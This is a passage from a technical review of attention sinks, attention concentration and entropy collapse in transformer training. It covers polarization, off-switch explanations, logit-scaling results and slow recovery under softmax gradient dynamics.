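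The loss was close to its minimum after about 1,000 steps, but the start token's logits kept rising and its value kept shrinking. To explain this, Guo and colleagues assumed that the model had already learned the task and analysed only the start token's logit and value. If the value is fixed and harmless and the logit is α, the other tokens' combined weight is roughly proportional to exp(−α). Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the unwanted output, so it is proportional to exp(−2α). The logit's growth rate is also proportional to exp(−2α), so the logit grows like ½ log t.

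The weight on the other tokens therefore falls like 1/√t, which is a different rate from those in the earlier models:

| Model | Weight on other tokens falls like | Reduction from time 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, one token better, logistic loss | 1/t | 1,000 times |
| Start token used as an off switch | 1/√t | 32 times |
| Values and logits trained together, logistic loss | 1/log² t | 4 times |

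If instead the logit is large and fixed, gradient flow removes every part of the start token's value that affects the prediction. The remaining part adds the same number to the score of every possible next character, so it doesn't change the probabilities. With the 64 characters in the experiment, the removal shortens a random initial value to about an eighth of its length.

Guo and colleagues proved these two results separately, each with the other quantity held fixed. A simpler model shows both processes together. Suppose a head should output zero. The start token has a trainable value b and receives a weight of s. The only other token has a value of w in half the texts and −w in the rest, and it can't change because other positions need it. The average loss is ½(s²b² + (1 − s)²w²), and gradient flow on b and on the start token's logit a gives

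db/dt = −s²b

da/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − s)w² − sb²]

The value shrinks faster as the start token gains weight, and the logit rises faster as the value shrinks. If b and w are both 1 and the weights are equal at the start, the logit begins to rise only once b has shrunk a little. At time 1,000 the other token has about 2.4 per cent of the weight, and at time 10,000 about 0.7 per cent.

As in the value–softmax model, each value moves at a speed proportional to its attention weight, and logits rise for tokens that do better than average. The sink token's value shrinks here because the target is zero. The other token's value must be held fixed, since otherwise training could also shrink it and no sink would be needed.

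Guo and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models. One head in Llama 2 7B attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code, and removing its output harms predictions much more on code. In a late layer of OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to between 90 and 100 per cent. These tokens' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the logit gap grew roughly like log t. Guo and colleagues nevertheless call the evidence for logarithmic growth in large models inconclusive.

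### When normalization makes a sink necessary

Ran-Milo goes further and proves that a softmax model can't succeed without a sink on a task much like the one Guo and colleagues used. The model must average the earlier tokens at a trigger and output zero everywhere else. The theorem also implies that the sink's value is small. The start token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is one, and the correct output there is zero. The length of its value vector, once multiplied by the output matrix, therefore can't exceed the model's worst-case error.

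For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved the weaker result that, in almost every sequence whose trigger is at the third position or later, at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In experiments with 16-token sequences, every head of a two-layer softmax model with two heads per layer formed a sink. A four-layer model with four heads per layer had strong sinks in some heads, but at least one head gave the start token almost no weight. ReLU models solved the task without sinks.

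Ran-Milo concludes that normalization, not training dynamics, drives sinks. The theorem justifies that conclusion for this task. The comparison with ReLU is weaker evidence, because replacing softmax also changes the gradients and therefore the path of training. The theorem also doesn't determine which heads or layers will form sinks in a deep network. Ran-Milo suggests that answering this would require analyzing how training selects among the valid solutions, so implicit bias still has a role.

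### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) looks for a benefit of sinks to the network as a whole. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. The paper bounds how much changing one token can affect another by summing all the paths between them through the layers, each weighted by the attention along it. Attention that goes to the first token isn't available for the other paths, so sinks limit the mixing.

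This predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention rises from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the texts. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts, although the models reached similar losses.

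They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the network without the start marker. That could partly be because removing the marker damages the model in other ways. In a small model they trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks must be useful because they are widespread and gradient descent produces them although the training objective doesn't explicitly reward them. That doesn't follow, because an implicit bias can produce a pattern that brings no benefit. Their experiments are better support for the claim that sinks help. The experiments also fit the off-switch explanation, because a head that outputs almost nothing mixes almost nothing between tokens, and a longer text contains more irrelevant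 tokens to filter out.

### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained a series of small language models, with about 60 million parameters excluding word embeddings, to find out what affects sinks. In their standard set-up, sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common afterwards. Smaller learning rates delayed and weakened them, even with additional steps to compensate.

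Sinks disappeared when the researchers trained on much less text for the same number of steps. The value–softmax model doesn't depend on the amount of data, because it contains only one input. Without weight decay, 15 per cent of heads had a sink. The share rose to 18 per cent at the usual strength of 0.1 and 41 per cent at 0.5, but at 5.0 there were almost no sinks and the model had learned much less.

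Normalization had a larger effect. With sigmoid attention, normalizing the weights raised the share of heads with a sink from 0.4 to 30 per cent. At one billion parameters, 45 per cent of heads had a sink with softmax, compared with 2.5 per cent with unnormalized sigmoids. The off-switch explanation and polarization both predict this, so these results don't favor one over the other.

### The problem of small values

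In the one-hot theorem, the winning token's value projection grows without limit and supplies the whole output. If language models worked this way, setting the first token's value to zero would greatly reduce performance. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that this value is already close to zero in several language models with ordinary softmax attention, and that setting it to exactly zero barely reduces performance.

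A finite target doesn't solve the problem, because a target short enough to keep the value small also leaves little time for polarization. In the earlier square-loss example, the leader reached 98 per cent of the weight only with a target of length 10, and its value also grew to about 10. Getting the same concentration with a value of about 1 would require the logits to learn 100 times as fast as the values.

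In an experiment that adds to this difficulty, Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra key with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in 73 per cent of heads, and the model predicted text about as well as before. Because the extra value couldn't grow, feedback between attention and values can't have produced these sinks. When the researchers trained the extra value as well as the key, the share was again 73 per cent.

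They then fixed the additional value at different lengths, always in the same direction:

| Length of fixed value | Heads with a sink on the additional key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 4% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 26% |

Heads stopped using the additional key as its value grew, and many went back to the first token, whose value training could still adjust. The off-switch explanation predicts this. The result doesn't rule out that some heads use a sink to add a useful constant, because an arbitrary fixed vector is unlikely to be the right one.

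Not all sinks have small value vectors, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information to many positions. In one broadcasting layer, the sinks' value vectors were about as long as those of other tokens. Polarization is a more plausible explanation for broadcasting sinks. In the paper's small trained models, sinks grew stronger as the required output came closer to zero, which again suggests that they let a head do nothing.

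### Do massive activations come from the same process?

Varre and colleagues suggest that polarization could also produce massive activations. In their tied model, where one matrix supplies both the logits and the values, the winning token's vector grew without limit as attention became one-hot.

The tied model reproduces a sink with a huge vector, but it uses that vector directly as the value, so the sink's value is huge too. In real models, the sink has a large vector but a small value, which is possible only because normalization and a separate value matrix, both missing from the tied model, come between the vector and the value.

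Sinks can also form without massive activations. In the experiment with additional keys, Gu and colleagues found sinks in most heads but no massive activations. Guo and colleagues found that three-layer transformers trained with Adam developed a start-token vector that grew steadily throughout training. With stochastic gradient descent, sinks still formed but the huge vector didn't appear. If polarization under gradient flow were enough to produce massive activations, plain gradient descent should have produced them too.

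*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early feedforward blocks, which strongly amplify any vector that points in a particular direction. Later layers carry the result forward. Normalization then turns these huge vectors into nearly the same vector in every text, so their keys are nearly constant. Heads whose queries point toward those keys form sinks. Guo and colleagues found support for part of this account. When they disabled the first layer of a trained three-layer model, the start token's huge vector disappeared, and its attention logits and value in the next layer returned to normal.

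*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports large first-token vectors and strong sinks in the same middle-to-late layers of a model with the Pythia-410M architecture. Both were much weaker in a version with a gate that could reduce each head's output. The gate gives a head another way to turn off, so this result also fits the off-switch explanation.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations are partly compatible. Normalization can create the need for a sink, and limiting the mixing between tokens can make the sink useful. Training still determines which token becomes the sink and whether several tokens share the role. Gu and colleagues trained models with a prefix of five tokens that were visible to every position and excluded from the prediction loss. The sink could form on any of these tokens, but it formed on only one. Polarization or a small initial advantage might explain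 why the tokens didn't share the role, which the need for a sink doesn't explain by itself.

Tracking a sink's value vector through training could distinguish the explanations. If polarization creates the sink, the value vector should grow in the direction that lowers the loss as attention to the sink increases. If the head is learning to turn off, the value vector should shrink, as it did in OLMo. The same measurement on broadcasting sinks would show whether polarization accounts for them.

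Another test is to give every head a separate off switch, such as an extra key with a value of zero, and measure how the head divides its remaining attention among the real tokens. Polarization is a reason to expect that attention to concentrate more than the task requires, because in the value–softmax model with logistic loss, adding a zero-valued option to the denominator doesn't prevent attention from becoming one-hot in the limit. The off-switch explanation gives no reason to expect this extra concentration.

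The most direct test would start every text with the same four markers and require a constant, nonzero output at every position. A head could then spread its attention evenly over the markers without increasing the loss. If polarization is at work, one marker should still draw most of the attention, and its value should grow as its share of attention grows. Which marker this is should vary from run to run.

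## How concentrated is attention in trained language models?

Many heads in large language models put most of their attention on one token, usually an attention sink. Much less is known about how they divide the rest. Training can sharpen attention, sometimes so fast that learning becomes unstable. Longer texts spread attention out again unless the gaps between logits also grow.

### Softmax and sigmoid at 7 billion parameters

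Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models released by Ramapuram and colleagues. One uses softmax attention and the other uses sigmoids without normalization. Both have the same hyperparameters and were trained with the same amount of compute.

The researchers ran both models on 1,000 samples of at most 256 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. At each position, they recorded the share of a head's attention weight that went to its top token, then averaged these shares to get one sparsity score per head. A head scores 1 if it puts all its weight on one token at every position, and about 0.024 if it always spreads its weight evenly over 256-token texts. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the shares for an evenly spread head are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down to 1/256, which average about 0.024.

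The softmax heads were significantly sparser. Varre and colleagues plot the distribution of scores without giving averages or counts, so their result shows which model is more concentrated but not how many heads are close to one-hot.

A sigmoid head can also score high. With logits of −5 and −10, the sigmoid weights are about 0.0067 and 0.000045, so the first token has 99.3 per cent of the total, just as it would under softmax. But the sigmoid head's output is close to zero, whereas a softmax head would output nearly the whole first value vector.

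Because the models match in other respects, the difference in sparsity probably comes from the attention function. But sigmoid attention lacks softmax's shared denominator and also has weights that level off at 1, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also can't separate a bias in training from a need for sinks, because a sigmoid head can turn itself off without a sink. And a head that always copies the previous token gets the same high score as a head that always attends to the start marker, although copying requires concentrated attention.

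### Entropy collapse

Very concentrated attention sometimes accompanies failed training. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked the average entropy of attention in models for images, speech and text. Entropy tended to drop sharply when the loss began to oscillate or diverge. When they doubled the usual learning rate of a vision transformer, its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training failed. They called this entropy collapse.

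To test whether sharper attention causes the instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all the attention logits of a vision transformer by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the drop was smaller and the model recovered, although it ended with lower accuracy. They attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss surface, which only the early change increased enough to make gradient steps overshoot.

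The experiment shows that a sudden increase in the logits can destabilize training. It is weaker evidence about entropy itself, because multiplying the logits by ten also multiplies the gradients that flow back through them.

Zhai and colleagues also proved how low entropy can go for logits of a given size. Entropy is lowest when one logit exceeds all the others by the same gap. With 256 tokens and a gap of 5, the entropy is 4.16, equivalent to an even spread over 64 tokens. With a gap of 10, it is 0.13, equivalent to 1.1 tokens. The largest singular value of the combined key–query matrix limits the gap, so a moderate increase in that value can allow a very large drop in entropy.

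Their remedy, σReparam, divides every weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a single learned number. The model can still represent the same functions, but that number now controls the matrix's overall size. Under standard training, a vision transformer diverged for seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. With σReparam, all eight converged, even without the usual normalization layers, and reached an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent on ImageNet. Since the method changes every linear layer, the improvement may not come from attention alone.

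### Why larger logits matter so much

Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, attribute entropy collapse to softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the logits. If N logits are independent and normally distributed with a small variance σ², the expected entropy is approximately

log N − (N − 1)σ²/(2N)

and it keeps falling as the variance grows. They illustrated this with 200 tokens and a single query, and compared softmax with a ReLU kernel. The kernel sets the negative entries of queries and keys to zero, takes their dot products and divides each by the sum.

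| Standard deviation of logits | Softmax entropy | Equivalent number of tokens | ReLU kernel entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 134 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 40 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 1.01 | 5.0 |

Doubling all the queries doubles every ReLU dot product, so the factor cancels when the kernel divides by the sum. The overall size of the queries and keys therefore doesn't affect the attention weights, but changes in their directions can still make the weights one-hot. For example, if the query is (1, 0) and the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), all the weight is on the first token.

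Hong and Lee trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 10,000 steps on texts of 768 tokens. With softmax, attention entropy fell steadily, gradients grew, and the training loss ended higher than with the ReLU kernel. Standard softmax attention also did worse than QK-LayerNorm, a version that standardizes the queries and keys before taking their dot products. In GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), the entropy of the first layer fell almost to zero early in training while the gradients rose sharply.

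They also trained a five-layer model that contained only self-attention, using plain stochastic gradient descent. The model had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. Its softmax attention collapsed to zero entropy early in training, and the loss spiked at the same time. The collapse therefore doesn't require feedforward layers or a large model.

For the small model, the final loss exceeded its best value by an average of 2.30 for softmax, 2.18 for σReparam, 1.14 for QK-LayerNorm and 1.03 for the ReLU kernel, across learning rates from 0.00001 to 10. Attention still collapsed with σReparam, so controlling the size of the weight matrices was not enough to keep attention spread out, at least in this setting.

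Hong and Lee attribute the growing gradients to the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, whose rows are the attention weights at each position. For N positions, the norm is 1 when every row is uniform and √N when every row is one-hot. It appears in an upper bound on how strongly an attention layer can amplify changes to its input, so the bound rises as attention concentrates.

But the norm doesn't depend on which tokens the rows select. It is √N both when every position attends only to itself and when every position attends to the same token. In the first case the weights pass each vector through unchanged, while in the second a change to the shared token reaches all N outputs. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) makes the related objection that the Frobenius norm adds up effects across tokens and obscures what happens in each row. Transformers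 also handle texts of different lengths without the loss of stability that such bounds suggest.

Most heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model have strong attention sinks, yet the model trained successfully. This is a stronger reason to doubt that low entropy alone makes training fail. The cause of failure may be a rapid increase in the logits rather than the concentrated attention that results.

Large batches can cause such an increase. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MERIT*, trained GPT-2 models with batches of 1,000 to 8,000 sequences, which call for high learning rates. With AdamW, the largest attention logit rose sharply and attention became nearly one-hot. Their optimizer, MERIT, restrains extreme query and key weights by scaling each update according to the largest entries of the weight matrix. LAMB, an earlier large-batch optimizer, uses the matrix's L2 norm instead.

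| Model | Validation loss with AdamW | With LAMB | With MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3.470 | 3.355 | 3.280 |
| 355 million parameters | 3.172 | 3.068 | 2.982 |
| 770 million parameters | 3.039 | 2.971 | 2.897 |

MERIT did better at every size and kept the largest logits in the middle layer lower than LAMB did. But it also changes the updates to all the other weights, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from less concentrated attention.

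### Upper layers that sharpen too early

Attention can also sharpen too early without making training fail. In a deep transformer, the upper layers attend to features that the lower layers are still learning. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, found that the upper layers of GPT-style models can form sharp attention patterns before those features have settled. A bad early pattern is then hard to undo, because softmax passes very little gradient to tokens with little attention weight.

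The test used a 20-layer model with 270 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text. Early in training, the queries and keys in the upper ten layers had a quarter of their normal learning rate, and everything else was unchanged. This restriction ended once the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, but no sooner than 3 per cent of the way through training and no later than 12 per cent.

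Averaged over three runs, the final loss fell from 3.288 to 3.270. This lowered the perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 26.80 to 26.30. The modified models needed 13 per cent fewer training tokens to reach the normal models' final loss, and their average score on seven benchmarks rose by 0.4 percentage points. Slower learning in general doesn't explain the gain, because halving the whole model's learning rate raised the perplexity to 31.42.

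The restriction delayed sharp attention in the upper layers from 3 per cent to 20 per cent of training, but not in the lower layers. It also made the model rely less on upper-layer attention. When Zhu and colleagues set the upper layers' queries and keys to zero, which makes attention uniform, the normal model's perplexity rose by 82 at the 3 per cent mark and by 146 at the end of training. The modified model's perplexity rose by 0.35 and 17 at the same points.

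The benefit was smaller in a larger model with 700 million parameters and 7 billion training tokens. Perplexity fell by 0.13, and the saving in training tokens was just under 8 per cent.

The problem nearly disappeared in a LLaMA-style model of the original size, where slowing the upper queries and keys lowered the perplexity by only 0.02. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the difference to the feedforward layers. LLaMA uses gated ones, which multiply two computed signals together, while GPT-style layers use a single signal. Early in training, a feature that only one of the signals has picked up has less effect on the product. Single comparison runs gave these results:

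| Feedforward layer | Normal perplexity | With slower upper queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Single signal (GELU) | 26.74 | 26.15 |
| Gated (SwiGLU) | 26.21 | 26.10 |
| Gated (GEGLU) | 26.36 | 26.31 |

Gating the feedforward layers gave most of the improvement that slower queries and keys gave. Three per cent of the way through training, the signals that the gated layers added to the upper layers were less than half as large as those from standard GPT-style layers, and attention in the upper layers was less sharp.

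Merely keeping attention spread out, by imposing a minimum entropy on the upper layers, helped much less, improving perplexity only slightly. What the upper layers attend to while their attention sharpens seems to matter more than how low their entropy gets.

The study's results are consistent with the theory that the relative speed of the logits affects how soon attention concentrates. They don't show whether this concentration is an implicit bias, because sharp patterns may be useful for predicting text. Slower learning of queries and keys isn't always better, since Vashisht and Ramaswamy found small gains from speeding it up in experiments where attention would otherwise have stayed too diffuse.

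### How large a gap does concentration need?

Zhu and colleagues also give a simple lower limit on the range of the logits. Suppose that one of N tokens has a weight of at least 1 − ε. The other N − 1 tokens share at most ε, so the smallest of their weights is at most ε/(N − 1). The largest weight is therefore at least (1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε times the smallest. The logarithm of this ratio is the gap between the largest and smallest logits, so

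largest logit − smallest logit ≥ log[(N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε]

For one of 8,192 tokens to get 90 per cent of the attention, the logits must span at least log(8,191 × 9), or about 11.2. The same formula gives these minimum ranges:

| Tokens available | 50% on one token | 90% on one token | 99% on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 8,192 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 13.6 |
| 131,072 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 16.4 |

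The minimum is enough only if all the other logits are equal. If some are close to the largest, the range has to be wider.

These ranges are small compared with the logits of models whose training fails. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss diverged once the largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000. A large maximum doesn't guarantee a large gap, since all the logits could be large together. A head can also be almost one-hot with logits hundreds of times smaller than 10,000, which is another reason to treat concentration and instability as separate problems.

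### Longer texts spread attention out

Each additional token takes some weight from the others, so if the logits don't grow, attention becomes more diffuse as the text gets longer. Suppose that one token's logit is 5 above all the others. It gets 60 per cent of the attention among 100 tokens but only 1.5 per cent among 10,000. Multiplying the logits by a factor proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens, prevents this:

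| Number of tokens | Top weight with a fixed lead of 5 | Top weight when the lead grows like log n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 73% |

*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that log n is the critical rate in a simplified attention layer. In the simplest case, every token has a similarity of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. The logits are these similarities multiplied by γ log n, where γ is now a constant that sets the strength of the scaling. A token's logit for itself then exceeds its logit for any other token by γ(1 − ρ) log n, so its attention weight on itself is n^(γ(1 − ρ)) times its weight on any other token.

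There are n − 1 other tokens, so the outcome depends on whether γ(1 − ρ) is above or below 1. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2. Below the threshold, attention becomes almost uniform as the text grows, and a single layer makes all the tokens' vectors nearly identical unless it has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Above the threshold, each token attends only to itself and the layer does nothing useful. At the threshold, a token gives itself half of its attention and divides the rest among the others. When the similarities vary more, there can also be an intermediate range where attention settles on a small group of relevant tokens.

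The right rate depends on how the logits are distributed. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, model the logits at the start of training as random and normally distributed, and their critical scaling is √(log n), as Chen and colleagues explain. The largest of n such logits moves further above the average as n increases, so a smaller scaling factor is enough. Giorlandino and Goldt describe entropy collapse and the merging of tokens' vectors as opposite failures that poor starting weights can cause.

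Both analyses concern untrained attention. Chen and colleagues tested their predictions by passing random vectors through a single layer, so their results don't show how diffuse attention is in a trained model. Training on long texts can enlarge the gaps between logits. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks became more common as they trained models on longer texts, the opposite of what we would expect if logits were fixed.

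*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* reports that the outputs of attention layers vary less on longer inputs, even in the frontier models of its time. This is a possible sign that attention spreads over more tokens as inputs get longer, since averaging over more tokens would reduce the variance by canceling differences between them. But the outputs would also vary less if heads put more weight on a sink with a small, constant value vector, so the finding doesn't prove that attention becomes more even.

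### What model builders do about concentration

Some architectural changes limit the logits, some give heads an alternative to sinks, and others deliberately sharpen attention on long texts.

Normalizing queries and keys limits the logits, and according to Hong and Lee, it has become a widely used component of recent language models. The limit grows with the size of the head. Standardizing a query or key with d entries gives it length √d, so after the usual division by √d, no logit can exceed √d. That is 8 for a head with 64 dimensions and 11.3 for one with 128. If one of 8,192 keys matches the query perfectly and the rest are at right angles to it, the matching token gets 27 per cent of the attention in the smaller head and 91 per cent in the larger one.

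In practice the limit is looser, because QK-LayerNorm also multiplies the standardized queries and keys by learned scale parameters. Hong and Lee found that without restriction, these parameters grew rapidly in some layers of their small model, and attention entropy fell again. Fixing the parameters at 1 kept the entropy higher. Clipping the parameters also helped, but clipping only their gradients left large differences between layers. Query–key normalization can therefore prevent collapse, but only if training also restricts the learned scale.

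A learned constant in the softmax denominator, as in GPT-OSS, lets a head reduce its output without a sink. An output gate does the same by multiplying the head's output by a number that depends on the input. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that gating weakens sinks, improves performance and reduces the damage from storing a model's numbers at lower precision. It also reports that such structural remedies have been a focus of research only since 2025.

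Attention can remain concentrated even when there are fewer sinks. A gate or a constant can remove the start marker's 80 per cent share while one of the other words still dominates.

Several methods sharpen attention on long texts. According to Chen and colleagues, Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT multiply the logits by a factor proportional to log n, while YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, uses (log n)². These methods can be combined with query–key normalization because normalization controls the size of the queries and keys, while the length factor compensates for the growing number of tokens.

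### How many heads are close to one-hot?

How concentrated attention appears depends heavily on the threshold and on whether sinks count. Using a 30 per cent threshold, Gu and colleagues find a sink at the first token in nearly every head of Llama 3 8B. Using an 80 per cent threshold, Barbero and colleagues find one in about half the heads of the smallest Llama 3.1 model and about three quarters of those in the larger two. These are minimum figures, because they leave out heads that concentrate on any other token. The survey's figure of 98 per cent is less informative because it refers to heads in LLaMA and similar models in which the first token often gets more attention than any other, and the highest weight among thousands can still be very small.

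Attention can be fairly spread out by other measures, such as entropy, even when one token receives 80 per cent of the weight. If a head gives the first of 8,192 tokens 80 per cent of its weight and divides the rest evenly, its entropy is 2.3 nats, the same as an even spread over ten tokens. With 99 per cent on the first token, the entropy is 0.15 nats, equivalent to 1.2 tokens. An average of 80 per cent can also conceal variation between positions, since the head may give the first token all of its weight at four positions out of five and none at the fifth.

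The token with most of the weight may contribute little to the output. Sinks typically have small value vectors, so a head with 80 per cent of its attention on a sink can get nearly all its output from the other 20 per cent. In that case, whether the 20 per cent goes to one word or to hundreds matters more to the head's output than the concentration on the sink.

Entropy measurements need a correction for length, because positions later in a text have more tokens to spread their attention over. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which studied models during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, checked its results by measuring entropy only among the tokens with the most weight and, separately, over a fixed set of positions. Under both measures, some positions in the text still had much more concentrated attention than others. Reinforcement learning preserved these differences and didn't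 push all positions towards one-hot attention.

Near-one-hot heads are therefore common in large Llama models if attention to sink tokens is included, but the figures above don't show how common they are without it. To find out, researchers could leave out the sink tokens, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and report the top token's share at each position. That share is more informative for the theory of polarization than the total weight on the start marker.

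## What does early concentration cost a model?

Early concentration can make a prediction depend on a single token, and that dependence can be hard to undo. It also makes attention maps harder to interpret, because a head may attend to one token even though others would have worked equally well.

### Swapping one token

Varre and colleagues tested this dependence with a task in which any single token is enough to determine the answer. They divided a vocabulary into four non-overlapping groups, one for each label. Each sequence consisted of random tokens from one group, and the model had to identify the group. The model can solve this task with any attention weights, from one-hot to uniform.

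The experiments used small transformers trained on 10,000 sequences of 11 tokens, each ending in a classification token from which the model's answer is read. The models had one or two layers and one, two or four heads per layer. They had no position information or causal mask, so the order of the tokens didn't matter.

To attack a trained model, the researchers picked two test sequences with different labels and swapped the token in each that received the most attention from the classification token. The other tokens still pointed to the original label. A swap succeeded if the model gave a sequence the label of its new token. In a model with one single-head softmax layer, one swap could easily reverse the prediction.

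This can happen even when attention isn't one-hot. If all ten ordinary tokens support their own labels equally strongly, the new token determines the answer once it has more than half the weight, which requires a logit more than log 9, or about 2.2, above the other nine. Feedback between weights and values can lower this requirement further. In a one-layer model, a token also keeps its logit when it moves, because the logit depends only on that token and the classification token.

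Judging by the value–softmax model, the new token would be less likely to cause errors under unnormalized sigmoid attention. With logistic loss, all the sigmoid weights approach 1, so the new token would have only about a tenth of the total weight.

The attack became less effective as Varre and colleagues added heads or layers. They explain that the heads are still sparse but concentrate on different tokens. If four heads each attend to a different token and have equal influence, swapping one token changes the output of only one head. The researchers report the highest success rate for any head, so averaging over harmless heads doesn't explain the decline. But heads that share a task also concentrate more slowly in the value–softmax model, so each head may have been less sparse. A second layer could also help because the tokens have already exchanged information before reaching it.

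The swapped sequences are unlike anything in the training data, where tokens from different groups never occur together. Checking one token against another therefore did not help lower the training loss. It would help if tokens were sometimes misleading. Suppose there are two possible labels and each of nine tokens independently points to the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. A head that reads one token is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of all nine is wrong only 0.09 per cent of the time. With such data, spreading attention would lower the loss, so training would encourage it.

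*Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024) raises a similar concern about matching images with text. It argues informally that softmax tends to pick one of several equally relevant candidates, because a weight that is already larger grows more than the others. A word in a caption may describe many patches of an image, and a head that selects one patch ignores the rest.

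### Why a neglected token recovers slowly

Concentration does more lasting damage if a token with little weight later becomes the better one. The softmax Jacobian slows its recovery by shrinking both the gradient on its logit and the change in weight that each logit update produces. At a weight of 0.1 per cent, the two effects together slow recovery by a factor of about a million.

Xu and colleagues derived how long recovery takes when there are two options and one has a constant advantage over the other. They compared gradient flow on the logits with replicator dynamics, which has only one of the two factors, and with a flow that moves the weights directly and has neither. For an advantage of 1, their formulas give these times until the better option has half the weight:

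| Starting weight | Gradient flow on logits | Replicator dynamics | Flow on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

With gradient flow on the logits, recovery takes about ten times as long when the starting weight is ten times smaller. In attention trained with logistic loss, γ slows recovery further. At a loss of 0.01, γ is also about 0.01, so if the loss stayed at that level, each time in the first column would be about a hundred times as long.

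### Eight million steps near a poor choice

Reinforcement learning provides a well-studied example of this slow recovery. A policy gives each possible action a probability, and policy-gradient training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed policies that compute these probabilities with softmax. With a single situation and fixed rewards, each step changes the logit of action a by

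η π(a)(r(a) − r̄)

where η is the step size, π(a) is the action's probability, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. This is the equation for attention logits with fixed values, with rewards in place of value projections and without the factor γ.

An example with three actions, worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, illustrates the problem. In two runs, the worst action started with a probability of 94 per cent. When the best action started at 5 per cent and the middle one at 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the middle action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

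In the slow run, the middle action's logit initially rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the middle action is five times as probable. By the time the worst action has lost most of its probability, the middle action has nearly all of it.

Even then, the worst action slows the best one's progress by lowering the average reward. Suppose the middle action has a probability of 98 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each. The average reward is 0.893, slightly below the middle action's 0.9, so the middle action is still better than average. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.0069, compared with 0.0011 for the best action. The best action therefore falls further behind, and it starts to catch up only once its probability is about four times the worst action's.

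With five actions and another bad starting point, the policy stayed near a poor choice for about 8 million steps. By contrast, Mei and colleagues proved that if all K actions start equally likely, the average reward after t steps is within 5K²/t of the best possible. For five actions, the shortfall is at most 0.01 after 12,500 steps.

Attention usually starts out nearly uniform too, so it should avoid the worst of these traps when the values are fixed and independent. The danger is greater when the most useful token changes after attention has concentrated. This can happen in a deep network whose upper layers concentrate their attention too early.

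With fixed rewards, the policy eventually reaches the best action. Attention with trainable values has no such guarantee, because the value of a token with little weight barely changes while the leading token's value keeps improving. Even with square loss, which leaves every token some weight, that weight may be too small for the token to recover during a training run.

### Two ways to escape sooner

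Entropy regularization adds τ times the policy's entropy to the average reward, which favors spreading probability across actions. In the example with five actions, Mei and colleagues found that a τ of 0.2 made training converge much faster. They also proved that the distance to the regularized optimum shrinks exponentially, whereas without regularization the shortfall in reward shrinks only like 1/t.

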